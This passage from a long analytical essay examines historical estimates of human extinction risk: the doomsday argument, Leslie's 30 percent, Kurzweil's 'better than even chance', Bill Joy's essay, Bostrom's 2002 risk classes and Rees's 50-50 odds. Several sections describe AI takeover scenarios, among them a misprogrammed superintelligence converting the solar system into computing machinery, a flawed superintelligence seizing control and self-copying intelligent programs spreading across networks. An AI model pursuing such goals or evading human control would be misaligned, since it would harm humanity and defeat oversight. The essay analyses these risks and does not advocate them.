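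Bostrom's best answer to objections of this kind is the amnesia chamber, a thought experiment in which you have forgotten when you were born and are about to find out. If your birth rank turned out to be 10 trillion, this would prove that humanity lasts a long time. A low rank must therefore be at least slight evidence against a long future, because your beliefs would be inconsistent if learning your rank could raise your confidence in a long future but never lower it. The possibility of a high rank also answers Greenberg's complaint that no observation could have pointed away from early extinction.

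The chamber thought experiment does not quite settle the matter, because nobody has been in such a chamber. By 2002, Bostrom doubted whether one could describe a state of ignorance that keeps all our evidence about nuclear war and disease but removes every clue to our place in history. He called this a loose end that doubters may cling to. Sober went further, arguing that any claim about how we came to be sampled is empirical and has testable consequences, and that the tests count against both Leslie's and Gott's versions of the doomsday argument.

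### Bostrom's verdict and later work

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom defended the doomsday argument against most of its critics and then rejected it. Its central premise, which he called the self-sampling assumption, is that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. The argument needs everybody to use a class that includes people at all stages of human history. Bostrom concluded that the choice of class is partly subjective, and that one person may legitimately use different classes at different times. Someone who picks a narrower class can therefore resist the doomsday conclusion without making a mistake. This weakens Leslie's figure, because a person may accept the argument's shift in probability without anyone else having a reason to accept it.

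In 2006, Neal proposed instead that people should use everything they know about themselves, including all their memories, and ask how probable it is that someone with exactly those memories exists. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) says this method cancels Leslie's version of the argument without needing a reference class, but leaves open whether Gott's version also fails. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* analyses a similar case, in which the probability that a particular woman, Alice, exists with her birth rank and all her other properties is the same small number for any total population large enough to include her. Her existence rules out smaller totals but does not favour an early end over a late one.

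*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) makes a similar argument, but starts from our apparent importance rather than our birth rank. Many people who worry about extinction think that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet secured its future by settling other planets. If so, our generation has extraordinary influence over the future, and it would be surprising to find ourselves in that position. Mogensen's argument is meant to avoid the fatal flaw in the Carter–Leslie version, but it was published too late to support Leslie's estimate.

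### The 30 percent without the doomsday argument

If the argument fails, Leslie's figure returns to his starting point, a 5 percent risk of extinction from all causes over five centuries. Undecided readers can redo the weighted average with their own numbers. For example, someone who gives the argument a 10 percent chance of applying at full strength should put the risk at about 14 percent. Even a small chance that the argument is sound changes the estimate more than most disagreements about ozone or asteroids do.

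The doomsday argument doesn't help to estimate the risk from AI in particular. The size of the shift depends on how many people would ever live, not on what kills them, so the argument raises the probability of every cause of an equally early end in the same proportion. If AI accounted for a tenth of the 5 percent, it would also account for a tenth of the 30 percent.

The doomsday argument may not raise the probability that machines will replace humanity, which Leslie counted as extinction. If the machines are outside the reference class, the argument makes this outcome more probable, as it does every other way for humanity to end early. But if the machines are observers who belong in the class, and there are trillions of them, the argument makes their future less probable, as it does other long and populous histories.

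## Ray Kurzweil's "better than even chance" and Bill Joy's essay

Leslie reached his 30 percent by surveying the dangers and then applying the doomsday argument. The "better than even chance" that Joy printed beside it was not based on a calculation. Ray Kurzweil, who invented a reading machine for the blind and was well known for forecasting technology, offered it as his "own view" in a passage about life on other planets. He was estimating the chance that a civilisation will last long enough to merge with its computers.

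### Where the quotation comes from

Joy gave no source for the words "a better than even chance of making it through". They come from the epilogue to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a book Joy had first read as a partial preprint. Kurzweil gave these odds to "a planet approaching its pivotal century of computational growth" and said that the Earth was such a planet at the time.

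Kurzweil expected life to follow much the same course wherever it begins. Evolution produces a species that makes technology, the species eventually builds computers, and the computers soon overtake their inventors. The species then merges with its computers, which take over the work of its brain region by region. He considered each step inevitable unless the species destroys itself first, and he described several ways that could happen.

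Nuclear war was the familiar danger. He thought a fault or sabotage in nanobots, robots built atom by atom, was particularly likely. If they failed to stop copying themselves, they would spread like a cancer through living and much non-living matter. Larger self-copying robots could attack their makers. Engineered viruses could infect people before the merger, and software viruses could do so as computers replaced more of the brain.

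"Making it through" therefore means reaching the merger. The period to get through is the planet's "pivotal century", which for Earth must be the twenty-first, because Kurzweil expected that by 2099 there would no longer be a clear distinction between humans and computers.

This differs from avoiding extinction, because a nuclear war that left people alive but ended technical progress would count as a failure. A world in which software had replaced nearly all biological humans would count as a success. The list omits asteroids and other natural disasters, and it includes intelligent machines only as rogue robots and software viruses. Kurzweil left out the outcome that Moravec expected, in which machines outcompete people, presumably because he thought people would have joined the machines by then. The passage does not show how much of the risk he attributed to AI.

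"Better than even" is consistent with any risk of disaster below 50 percent, but Kurzweil probably had a substantial risk in mind, since people don't usually describe a near-certainty that way. He added that he had "always been accused of being an optimist", as if he expected others to put the chance of avoiding disaster lower.

The claim applies to planets in general, so astronomers could in principle check its consequences. Kurzweil supposed, for illustration, that one star in a million has a planet with life, which would make 100,000 such planets in our galaxy. If they all produce technology, as he believed they would, and more than half survive, the galaxy will eventually contain over 50,000 merged civilisations. He suggested that we may have failed to notice any visitors because their spaceships would be smaller than a grain of sand. That might explain why nobody has seen a spaceship,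 but not why civilisations that he thought could one day decide the fate of the universe have left no visible mark on the sky. The lack of visible evidence doesn't refute his estimate, though, because life may be much rarer than one star in a million.

### Kurzweil's reasons for optimism

Kurzweil defended his general optimism in the rest of the book and in his later dispute with Joy. He started from his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technology improves exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he contrasted this with the "intuitive linear" view of people who expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few did. In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that the rate of progress was doubling about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the old pace. The arithmetic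 works if the first decade runs at twice the old rate, the second at four times, and so on, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460.

Kurzweil's forecasts have a mixed record. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with predicting in 1990 that a computer would win at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 percent, but some independent estimates were much lower. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, a thousand dollars in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power he had projected. If computing power doubles every year, that is nearly seven years behind his schedule.

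Even if Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns held exactly, it would not make survival more likely, because faster progress brings weapons sooner as well as cures and leaves less time to prepare for the weapons. Kurzweil accepted that the new technologies were "empowering and amplifying our destructive impulses".

He also held that nobody could stop the development of intelligent machines. In an interview with Zacks (2000), in *The Story of the 21st Century*, he argued that any slightly more intelligent machine takes over its market, and that stopping the process would mean repealing "economic competition, free enterprise, capitalism". If he was right, humanity's chances of survival are worse, because one way of avoiding the dangers is ruled out. He used this claim to argue that people should steer technology instead. In dialogues in his book, an imaginary reader, later named Molly, objects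 that he calls the advance inexorable and then talks about choices. He replies that we can still shape its direction.

Kurzweil proposed using more technology to defend against dangerous technology. Antiviral drugs would protect people from engineered viruses, and defensive nanobots would find and destroy harmful ones. He admitted the defenders would have to multiply at least as fast as the attackers, but even that may not be enough. Suppose runaway nanobots double every hour, and the defenders start ten hours later from the same initial number and double at the same rate. The attackers will outnumber them by about 1,000 to 1 from then on, unless each defender can destroy many attackers or the attackers run out of material.

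Kurzweil's main evidence was the history of computer viruses. Some people had feared that they would destroy the networks they infected, but he estimated that by 2000 the harm they did was far less than 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers. He expected a "vastly more intense" response to replicators that could kill. But antivirus software improved because its makers could study the attacks that got through, and no one would survive to learn from a plague that killed everyone. The average damage from computer viruses is also a poor guide to the worst damage a replicator could do.

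The future he imagines in his book is not reassuring on this point. By 2099 Molly exists as software on the Web. She recalls "a number of serious incidents" with nanobots and says that scanning for viruses uses more than half of the Web's computing power. Fifteen years earlier, 90 percent of the Web's capacity had disappeared, and nobody ever adequately explained why. A somewhat larger failure could have killed most of the people who lived on the Web.

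Kurzweil hoped that careful engineering would prevent accidents. He compared nanobots with life-support systems in hospitals and pointed out that none of the world's tens of thousands of nuclear weapons had ever exploded by mistake. He conceded that this was "not entirely convincing" and considered deliberate attacks the greater danger. An attacker would not have to be suicidal, because nanobots could be programmed to multiply only in enemy territory.

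Finally, he argued that technology had done more good than harm so far. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *An Oral History Interview with Ray Kurzweil, Part 3 of 4*, he said that technology had helped kill a hundred million people in two world wars, but that life was much worse two hundred years ago, when life expectancy was thirty-seven. The comparison is sound, but a good record does not rule out a small chance of total disaster. If a new technology each century brought great benefits and a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity would have a 59 percent chance of surviving five centuries, and the survivors would have seen only the benefits.

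Kurzweil told Molly he believed the potential gains were worth the risk, but that he could not easily demonstrate this. The gain he cared about most was the expansion of the mind, which he called a spiritual quest. When she asked whether we were risking the survival of the human race for it, he answered, "Yeah, basically". His optimism was therefore partly a judgement about what the future could be worth, which is compatible with thinking the risk is close to 50 percent.

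### Whether a merger counts as survival

Kurzweil's case depends most on merger, because people who become the superhuman intelligences themselves have no rival species to fear. But the merger has to happen in time. He forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the computing capacity of a human brain in 2019 and of a thousand brains in 2029, when a range of neural implants would only just be coming into use. On this timetable, very capable machines exist for years before people merge with them, and the merger could not protect anyone during those years. AI has advanced much faster than brain implants since 1999, which widens the gap.

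A completed merger might not remove the rivals either. Kurzweil told Zacks that electronic circuits were already 10 million times faster than human ones. At that ratio, the biological part of a hybrid would slow down the rest, and a machine with no human part could outthink it. In his picture of 2099, many minds were built from models of the brain and never belonged to a particular person. *I Robot*, a profile of Kurzweil, reports his belief that superhuman computers will love and honour us because we will be their ancestors. Human children often honour their ancestors, but evolution and upbringing gave them those feelings, and somebody would have to find a way to give them to machines.

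It is also unclear whether the merged beings would be us. In his essay *Who am I*, Kurzweil points out that the atoms in his body and brain are not the ones he had a few weeks ago. Even neurons, which last much longer than most cells, keep replacing their molecules. A person therefore can't be a particular set of atoms, but may be the pattern they form. If so, the person could survive if that pattern continued in a computer.

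Kurzweil saw a problem with this. He asked Zacks to imagine that someone scanned his brain while he slept and built a new Ray Kurzweil, who told him in the morning that nobody needed the old one any more. He said he "might see some flaw in that philosophical perspective", because he would still be there in his old body. He hadn't worked out how a person could move from the old body to the new one.

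If a person is only a pattern, he should not object to being replaced by a copy, since the pattern survives. If he is right to object, the same worry arises when a surgeon replaces his brain bit by bit, because the result could be exactly the same machine, with the biological brain gone. One can reply that gradual replacement preserves continuity and never leaves two people with a claim to be Ray Kurzweil. But then survival depends on how the change is made, and a civilisation that chose fast copying over slow replacement would have killed its members without noticing. The copies' reports that they felt like the same people would not settle the matter, since any good copy would say so. When Molly insists in 2099 that she is still herself, Kurzweil answers that of course she feels that way now.

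Kurzweil expected machines to say that they were conscious and people to believe them, but he held that science cannot access another being's experience. If that belief were wrong, the merger would lead to the "zombie world" that Good had valued at zero.

In Kurzweil's 2099, humanity has not died out in the strict biological sense. A few people still think mainly with their original brains, and the law protects them. Molly calls them MOSHs, for "mostly original substrate humans", and says they are no longer easy to find. But unenhanced humans have clearly lost control of the world, and people without implants cannot hold a meaningful conversation with those who have them.

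The loss begins much earlier in the book. In 2029 a human judge officially runs a court, but a machine magistrate makes most of the decisions because the issues have become too complicated. "There's really no choice", Molly says. This closely resembles the drift into dependence that Kaczynski described and Joy found so alarming, except that here it is part of the good outcome. Someone who accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts but counted such a loss of control as a catastrophe would have to estimate a much higher risk than he did.

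### How Joy came to write his essay

Joy traced his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at the Telecosm technology conference. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from their panel. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. After reading a preprint Kurzweil gave him, he felt sure that Kurzweil was "understating the probability of a bad outcome".

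Joy began showing friends the Kaczynski passage, which Kurzweil had reprinted without naming its author until the next page. Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, about merging with robots. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010. He now thought progress could continue for thirty years, and that by 2030 people would be able to build computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000, which requires a doubling every eighteen months. He believed such computers would be powerful enough for the robots Kurzweil and Moravec had described, and he began to wonder whether his own work was helping to build a replacement for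 the human species.

The essay's central argument is that an engineered virus, a nanobot or a robot that builds others can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large facilities. Joy thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would eventually let small groups cause comparable destruction with knowledge alone. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, which gave them little reason to publicise the dangers.

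Joy feared that genetic engineering could lead to a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a grieving molecular biologist releases a disease that kills selectively. Like Leslie, he also feared grey goo from nanotechnology, and he thought the enabling breakthrough was quite likely within twenty years. He feared that robotics could produce a new species that would displace us, or lead to a merger in which "our humanity may well be lost".

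Joy's case about robots is the least developed of the three. It relies mostly on the growth of computing power and on Moravec's comparison with the marsupials of South America, which died out after competitors arrived from the north. Joy admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. His most original point came from his twenty years of trying to make software reliable. He believed that engineers overestimate their ability to design things, and he saw no reason to expect them to do better with robots.

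His emphasis on physical copying also led him to overlook a danger. He wrote that replication in a computer network is at worst a nuisance that disables machines or takes down a service. That fairly describes a simple virus, but an intelligent program that copied itself across a network would be more serious, because every copy could plan and act.

### The sentence and its footnote

Joy asked how great the extinction risks were and answered with the two figures in a single sentence. He never gave a probability of his own. He reported both numbers accurately, but he left out most of what a reader would need to compare them:

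| | Leslie | Kurzweil | Joy's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Survival perhaps as high as 70% | Survival above 50% | Risk of at least 30%; survival above 50% |
| Outcome to avoid | Human extinction, including replacement by computers | Self-destruction before the merger with computers | "Human extinction" for Leslie; not defined for Kurzweil |
| Causes | Every danger, natural or man-made | Nuclear war and self-replicating technologies | Not stated, though the question before it mentions nuclear weapons and the new technologies |
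| Period | Five centuries | One "pivotal century" | None |

Restoring the time periods to the two estimates changes the comparison considerably. Leslie's risk, if constant, comes to only about 7 percent per century, whereas Kurzweil's words allow almost 50 percent in the twenty-first century alone. Joy presented Kurzweil as the optimist of the two, but Kurzweil may have been the more pessimistic about that century. This is uncertain because he gave no exact number and the two men were worried about different outcomes.

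In note 9 to the sentence, Joy restored some of the missing information about Leslie. He named Leslie's book and quoted his explanation that the doomsday argument only revises estimates "which we generate when we consider various possible dangers". A careful reader could gather from this that the 30 percent was not about robots alone. However, the note omits the five centuries and introduces a mistake. Joy wrote that the probability of extinction is "substantially higher" if we accept the doomsday argument, which implies that the 30 percent leaves the argument out. Leslie had in fact used the argument to reach 30 percent, so anyone who followed Joy's note and adjusted the figure upwards would be counting the argument twice.

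Kurzweil's half of the sentence has no footnote. Joy kept the remark about being an optimist but replaced the references to the planet and its pivotal century with "we", which made the estimate sound like a direct answer to his question about extinction.

Leslie's and Kurzweil's figures are easy to mistake for estimates of AI risk because of where they appear. The opening pages of Joy's essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, are about intelligent robots, and robotics comes first in the magazine's summary of the technologies that threaten to make humans an endangered species. Someone who reads only the sentence with the figures can't tell that Leslie had included volcanoes and exploding stars, or that Kurzweil was thinking largely of nanobots.

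### Relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy considered several ways to avoid these dangers. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the rest. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the living world, but Joy feared that it could malfunction and attack what it was meant to protect. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

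Joy's model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that it would be harder to check whether companies had given up a profitable technology. Inspectors would need access to trade secrets, and scientists would have to swear an oath like the one doctors take and report violations even if it ended their careers. The precedent is also weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built up an enormous germ-warfare programme.

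Kurzweil replied in October 2000. He shared Joy's concerns and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but the two disagreed about how much technology to give up. Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He thought that banning the whole field would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it, and would stop research that could cure cancer. In the American Foundation for the Blind interview, he added that good and dangerous uses often need the same laboratory and knowledge, so people cannot simply keep one and drop the other.

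Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as the proposal by Drexler's Foresight Institute that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Another safeguard was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a nanobot must get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central computer, so the copying stops if the computer stops sending them. This would work well against accidents, but it would not stop an attacker who built nanobots without the safeguard, and Kurzweil considered attackers the greater danger.

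The philosopher Max More was much harsher in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He complained that Joy had ignored years of work on these dangers, though he misreported the essay's opening by naming Moravec instead of Searle in the conversation with Kurzweil. He thought the chance of relinquishment succeeding worldwide was "practically zero", because six billion people would never agree to it. He argued that if only responsible countries gave up the technologies, irresponsible ones would gain the advantage, so he wanted open societies to develop them faster. He called genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with runaway AI, and recommended absorbing machine intelligence quickly to avoid an "us-versus-them" situation.

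The dispute depends largely on what happens if relinquishment only partly works. Suppose the risk of extinction is 40 percent without relinquishment and 10 percent if it succeeds worldwide, which has a 5 percent chance of happening. If a failed attempt disarms responsible people and raises the risk to 45 percent, the overall risk rises to about 43 percent, and More is right to oppose relinquishment. If a failed attempt still slows everyone down and cuts the risk to 35 percent, the overall risk falls to about 34 percent. Joy and More each assumed one of these outcomes without showing that it was more likely.

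More's second objection did not depend on such a calculation. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that kills everyone one by one, and held that delaying the cure would be wrong. He would not necessarily support relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Joy, by contrast, wanted people to reconsider whether near-immortality was worth pursuing if it raised the risk of extinction.

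In an April 2000 article for *The Industry Standard*, Xerox's chief scientist John Seely Brown and the writer Paul Duguid argued that both optimists and pessimists about technology have tunnel vision. Joy and Kurzweil both assumed that they could predict the future by extending technical trends, but Brown and Duguid argued that nobody can do this because technology and society shape each other. Genetically modified food, for example, had looked unstoppable until the public turned against it. This is a good reason to doubt that dangerous technologies will arrive on schedule, but it also gives Joy some support, since it suggests that people can slow a technology they dislike. However, public opposition takes time to build and would not help against a sudden accident.

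Joy had already met milder versions of this reply. Friends had assured him that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such problems all day, and that experts had already written about all of it. He answered in the essay that knowing about a danger does not excuse failing to act on it. In October 2005, he and Kurzweil published a joint article in the *New York Times* criticising the release of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which they regarded as a recipe for a weapon. Kurzweil could accept relinquishment in this case because it was limited to a particular piece of knowledge.

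### Kurzweil's view of the danger after 2000

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in the same year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* gives its main forecast as follows. In the 2040s, the computing capacity produced each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Kurzweil added that engineers would need to learn the brain's methods as well as build the hardware. He gave more attention to hostile AI than in 1999, and conceded that nothing could protect people absolutely against a machine more intelligent than its makers. He hoped that such machines would reflect human values if they developed step by step in an open market. Customers reject products that harm them, but they cannot easily reject a machine that behaves well until it is too powerful to withdraw.

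In Edge's *What Are You Optimistic About?* (2007), Kurzweil said he was confident that information technology would bring rapid progress against disease and poverty, and optimistic, "but not necessarily confident", that humanity would escape the dangers of the same technologies. This fits his 1999 estimate, since a slightly better than even chance of survival is grounds for hope but not for confidence.

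His emphasis changed little after that. He told Fortune (2017) that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were "potentially existential risks", but that technology has historically helped us more than it has hurt us. The publisher of *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) calls the book "fundamentally optimistic". In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of updates from 2022 to 2025, he predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, would arrive by 2029.

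Kurzweil is not known to have given another probability since 1999, including in 2025 and 2026. His later statements mostly compare technology's benefits with its harms, and that comparison does not show whether he would still say "better than even".

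## Bostrom, Rees and Posner on the risk of catastrophe, 2002 to 2004

Bostrom, then at Yale University, argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent. The British astronomer Martin Rees gave present-day civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, wrote a book about catastrophes but did not estimate their overall probability. None of the three gave a separate figure for AI, though Bostrom took the risk from AI much more seriously than the other two.

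### Machines among Bostrom's dangers

Superintelligent machines or "uploads" (human minds copied into computers) could play a part in each of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster:

| Class | How machines could cause it | Bostrom's view of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bang (sudden extinction) | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone | Bangs are much likelier than crunches |
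| Crunch (people live on but never develop further) | Perhaps a superintelligence of limited ability holds humanity back for ever | Crunches are much less likely than bangs |
| Shriek (only a narrow part of a good future) | A flawed superintelligence, a single upload or the owners of the first superintelligence take over | "Substantial" |
| Whimper (what we value slowly disappears) | Uploads and machine minds that waste nothing on play outcompete those that do | "Significant" |

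The bang in the first row is Wiener's 1960 worry applied to a far more powerful machine. Bostrom imagined that the makers of a superintelligence might mistakenly turn a means into an end. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom ranked eleven "bangs", his term for sudden disasters that cause extinction, roughly by probability. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. Engineered viruses came fifth and asteroids tenth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim.

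If Bostrom's ranking is right, three other bangs are each at least as likely as a badly programmed superintelligence, which can therefore account for at most a quarter of the total risk from bangs. If bangs made up all of a 25 percent risk, its share would be at most about 6 percentage points. But Bostrom meant 25 percent as a minimum, and a flawed superintelligence also ranks second on his list of shrieks, so AI's full share could be much larger.

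The distinction between the two classes is also unclear. A superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it would not have caused a bang under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition. The result would still be an existential disaster, because a solar system full of calculating machinery would waste nearly all of humanity's potential.

In a footnote, Bostrom called the chance that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate humanity in a conventional war "extremely small", and cited Warwick as a defender of the idea. He worried instead about a machine whose intellectual advantage would make a war unnecessary.

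Bostrom nevertheless wanted superintelligence early. He thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help with other risks in the meantime, for example by speeding up defences against nanotechnological weapons. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk whenever it arrives, while nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk if it comes first and 5 percent if a superintelligence is there to help. Humanity's chance of surviving both is then about 86 percent if superintelligence comes first and 81 percent if it comes second. But if the extra years cut the risk from superintelligence to 2 percent, waiting would raise the chance to 88 percent. Bostrom's preference therefore depends on how much the extra time would improve the design of such machines, which he did not estimate.

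### Where the 25 percent comes from

Bostrom described two ways to estimate humanity's chances of survival. The direct way is to assign each possible disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one. Leslie worried that such a sum might exceed 100 percent, but it cannot if each figure is the probability that this particular disaster is the one that ends humanity. Bostrom ranked the disasters but did not publish a probability for any of them. The indirect way relies on general features of the world rather than guesses about future inventions, and he used such arguments to supplement his ranking.

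One such argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrial life although the universe has a vast number of planets. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space must therefore be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson called this step the Great Filter, and our prospects depend on whether we have already passed it.

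Suppose that only one suitable planet in a billion ever produces a space-colonising civilisation. If one in a billion gets as far as we have, nearly all civilisations like ours go on to succeed. If one in a thousand gets this far, only one in a million of those succeeds, and we are probably doomed. A civilisation could also choose to stay at home, which would leave the sky empty without any disaster. Bostrom thought the evidence fitted the more hopeful case, since early steps such as the first self-replicating molecules or sexual reproduction may have been extraordinarily unlikely. He wrote that discovering independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the filter still lies ahead.

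His own simulation argument was more pessimistic. A sufficiently advanced civilisation could run huge numbers of detailed simulations of its ancestors, and if many civilisations did this, almost all minds like ours would be simulated. Anyone who believes we are not in a simulation should therefore accept that either we will almost certainly never reach that stage, or almost no civilisation that reaches it runs many such simulations. The first possibility would be an existential disaster, but the second need not be, and the argument does not show how to divide the probability between them.

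Bostrom set the doomsday argument aside but used the length of human history to argue that most of the danger comes from our own technology. If natural hazards carried even a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about two in a billion. He also warned against inferring too much from past survival, so he left open how strong this evidence is.

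Bostrom found less useful evidence in psychology. Films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly and without warning, so he suggested that people may underrate the risk of dull disasters and overrate that of dramatic ones, such as attacks by robot warriors. Research on how people judge risks to themselves was contradictory. In one survey, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field, which looks like overconfidence, but another study found that people exaggerated many everyday health risks. He warned that even clear findings about personal risks might not apply to the end of the world.

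None of these arguments produces a number, and Bostrom did not show how he combined them. He called the 25 percent his "subjective opinion" and added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, which announced an early version of the work, he wrote of "a substantial probability", and the published figure may be little more than that phrase expressed as a number. He did not rely heavily on the figure, writing that even a risk of about 1 percent would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

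Another of his footnotes shows how widely such opinions can differ. President Kennedy is said to have once put the chance of a nuclear war with the Soviet Union at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Von Neumann, who helped shape American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it, though he gave no deadline.

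Bostrom's 25 percent has no deadline either. He comes closest to setting one when he says that the greatest risks "on the time-scale of a couple of centuries or less" come from advanced technology. But he is comparing the sizes of dangers there, not predicting when a disaster will happen, and some of his whimpers would take far longer than two centuries. Anyone who quotes the 25 percent as a risk for this century is adding a time limit that is not in the 2002 paper.

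In 2009, Bostrom counted three serious books and one major paper on existential risk in recent years. The books were by Leslie, Rees and Posner, and the paper was his own, from 2002. He reported, not quite accurately, that Rees gave us no better than a 50 percent chance of surviving the twenty-first century.

### Rees's even odds for civilisation

Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave "our present civilisation on earth" odds of "no better than 50-50" of surviving to the end of the century in *Our Final Hour* (Rees, 2003; quoted in Tickell's review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*). The book appeared in Britain as *Our Final Century*. When an interviewer for Vision's *Our Fragile Future* asked about these odds of survival, Rees clarified that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it "unlikely that everyone is going to be wiped out".

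Bostrom would have classed such a setback as endurable if the survivors rebuilt what they had lost, so Rees's 50 percent does not show that he was more pessimistic than Bostrom. If one such setback in ten ended in extinction or permanent collapse, for example, Rees's estimate would imply an existential risk of about 5 percent for the century.

The book's titles and marketing made the mistake easy. Rees had called it *Our Final Century?*, but his publisher deleted the question mark, he recalled in *How soon will robots take over the world?*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that he helped to found. The American publisher then changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. The British edition had the subtitle "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", and a blurb for *Our Final Hour* gave humanity "a mere" 50-50 chance of surviving the next century.

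Rees's main worry was that technology would give individuals the destructive power that only governments once had. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, published in Times Higher Education, Rees (2003) argued that a deadly engineered virus would not require an organised terror network, "just a fanatic or weirdo" with the mindset of people who design computer viruses. His argument depends on how many people have the means. If a million people could each start a deadly epidemic, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 63 percent. If only ten people had the means, the chance would be one in 100,000.

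However, he did not expect a single person to destroy the world. He thought a society in which millions of people could do that might be too unstable ever to exist, like a very high house of cards. Long before people had that power, they would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks. If these kept happening and everyone knew the next one couldn't be prevented, society might decay. Such decay could plausibly set civilisation back but would be unlikely to kill everyone, which fits what he told Vision.

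Rees also told Vision that the threat of an all-out nuclear exchange had receded since the Cold War, but that political changes over a hundred years could produce an equally serious stand-off. He did not combine these dangers in a calculation. He said he was no expert in many of the relevant sciences and had tried to quote people who were. A 50 percent risk over a century, if constant, is about 0.7 percent a year. Rees thought only an optimist would call such a setback unlikely, while Tickell had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense". Neither man gave reasons precise enough to choose between 50 percent and 20 percent.

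Intelligent machines play a very small part in Rees's case. None of the chapter titles in *Our Final Hour* mentions computers or AI. An early passage, reproduced in the blog post *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, starts with engineered viruses and drugs that change human character. It adds that we may "even one day" be threatened by runaway nanomachines "or by superintelligent computers". The article in Times Higher Education has almost the same sentence but leaves out the nanomachines and computers. The only advanced machines it mentions are "exotic" ones that might help life spread through the galaxy.

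Five years later, Rees wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He expected the dangers from biotechnology to arrive within ten to twenty years and treated AI as a question for later in the century. He repeated Good's idea that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention people need to make, and advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to such concepts. The foreword contains no odds for AI or for civilisation.

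Rees's later statements were similar in tone. While promoting his book *On the Future*, he told the Sunday Times, in an interview quoted by CSER, that we would have "a bumpy ride through this century" and would be lucky to escape some catastrophic setbacks. This suggests he thought at least one setback was more likely than not. But he gave social disruptions as an example, and these could be much milder than a nuclear war, so the remark is not a revision of his 50 percent estimate.

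### The bet on bioterror and bioerror

In 2002, Rees made one part of his argument testable by publicly betting $1,000 on a prediction about biotechnology, as The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* mentions. In the book's wording, he bet that an instance of bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would have killed a million people by 2020. The version in the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* requires "one million casualties" from a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Casualties can include people who fall ill and recover, so this version was easier for Rees to win.

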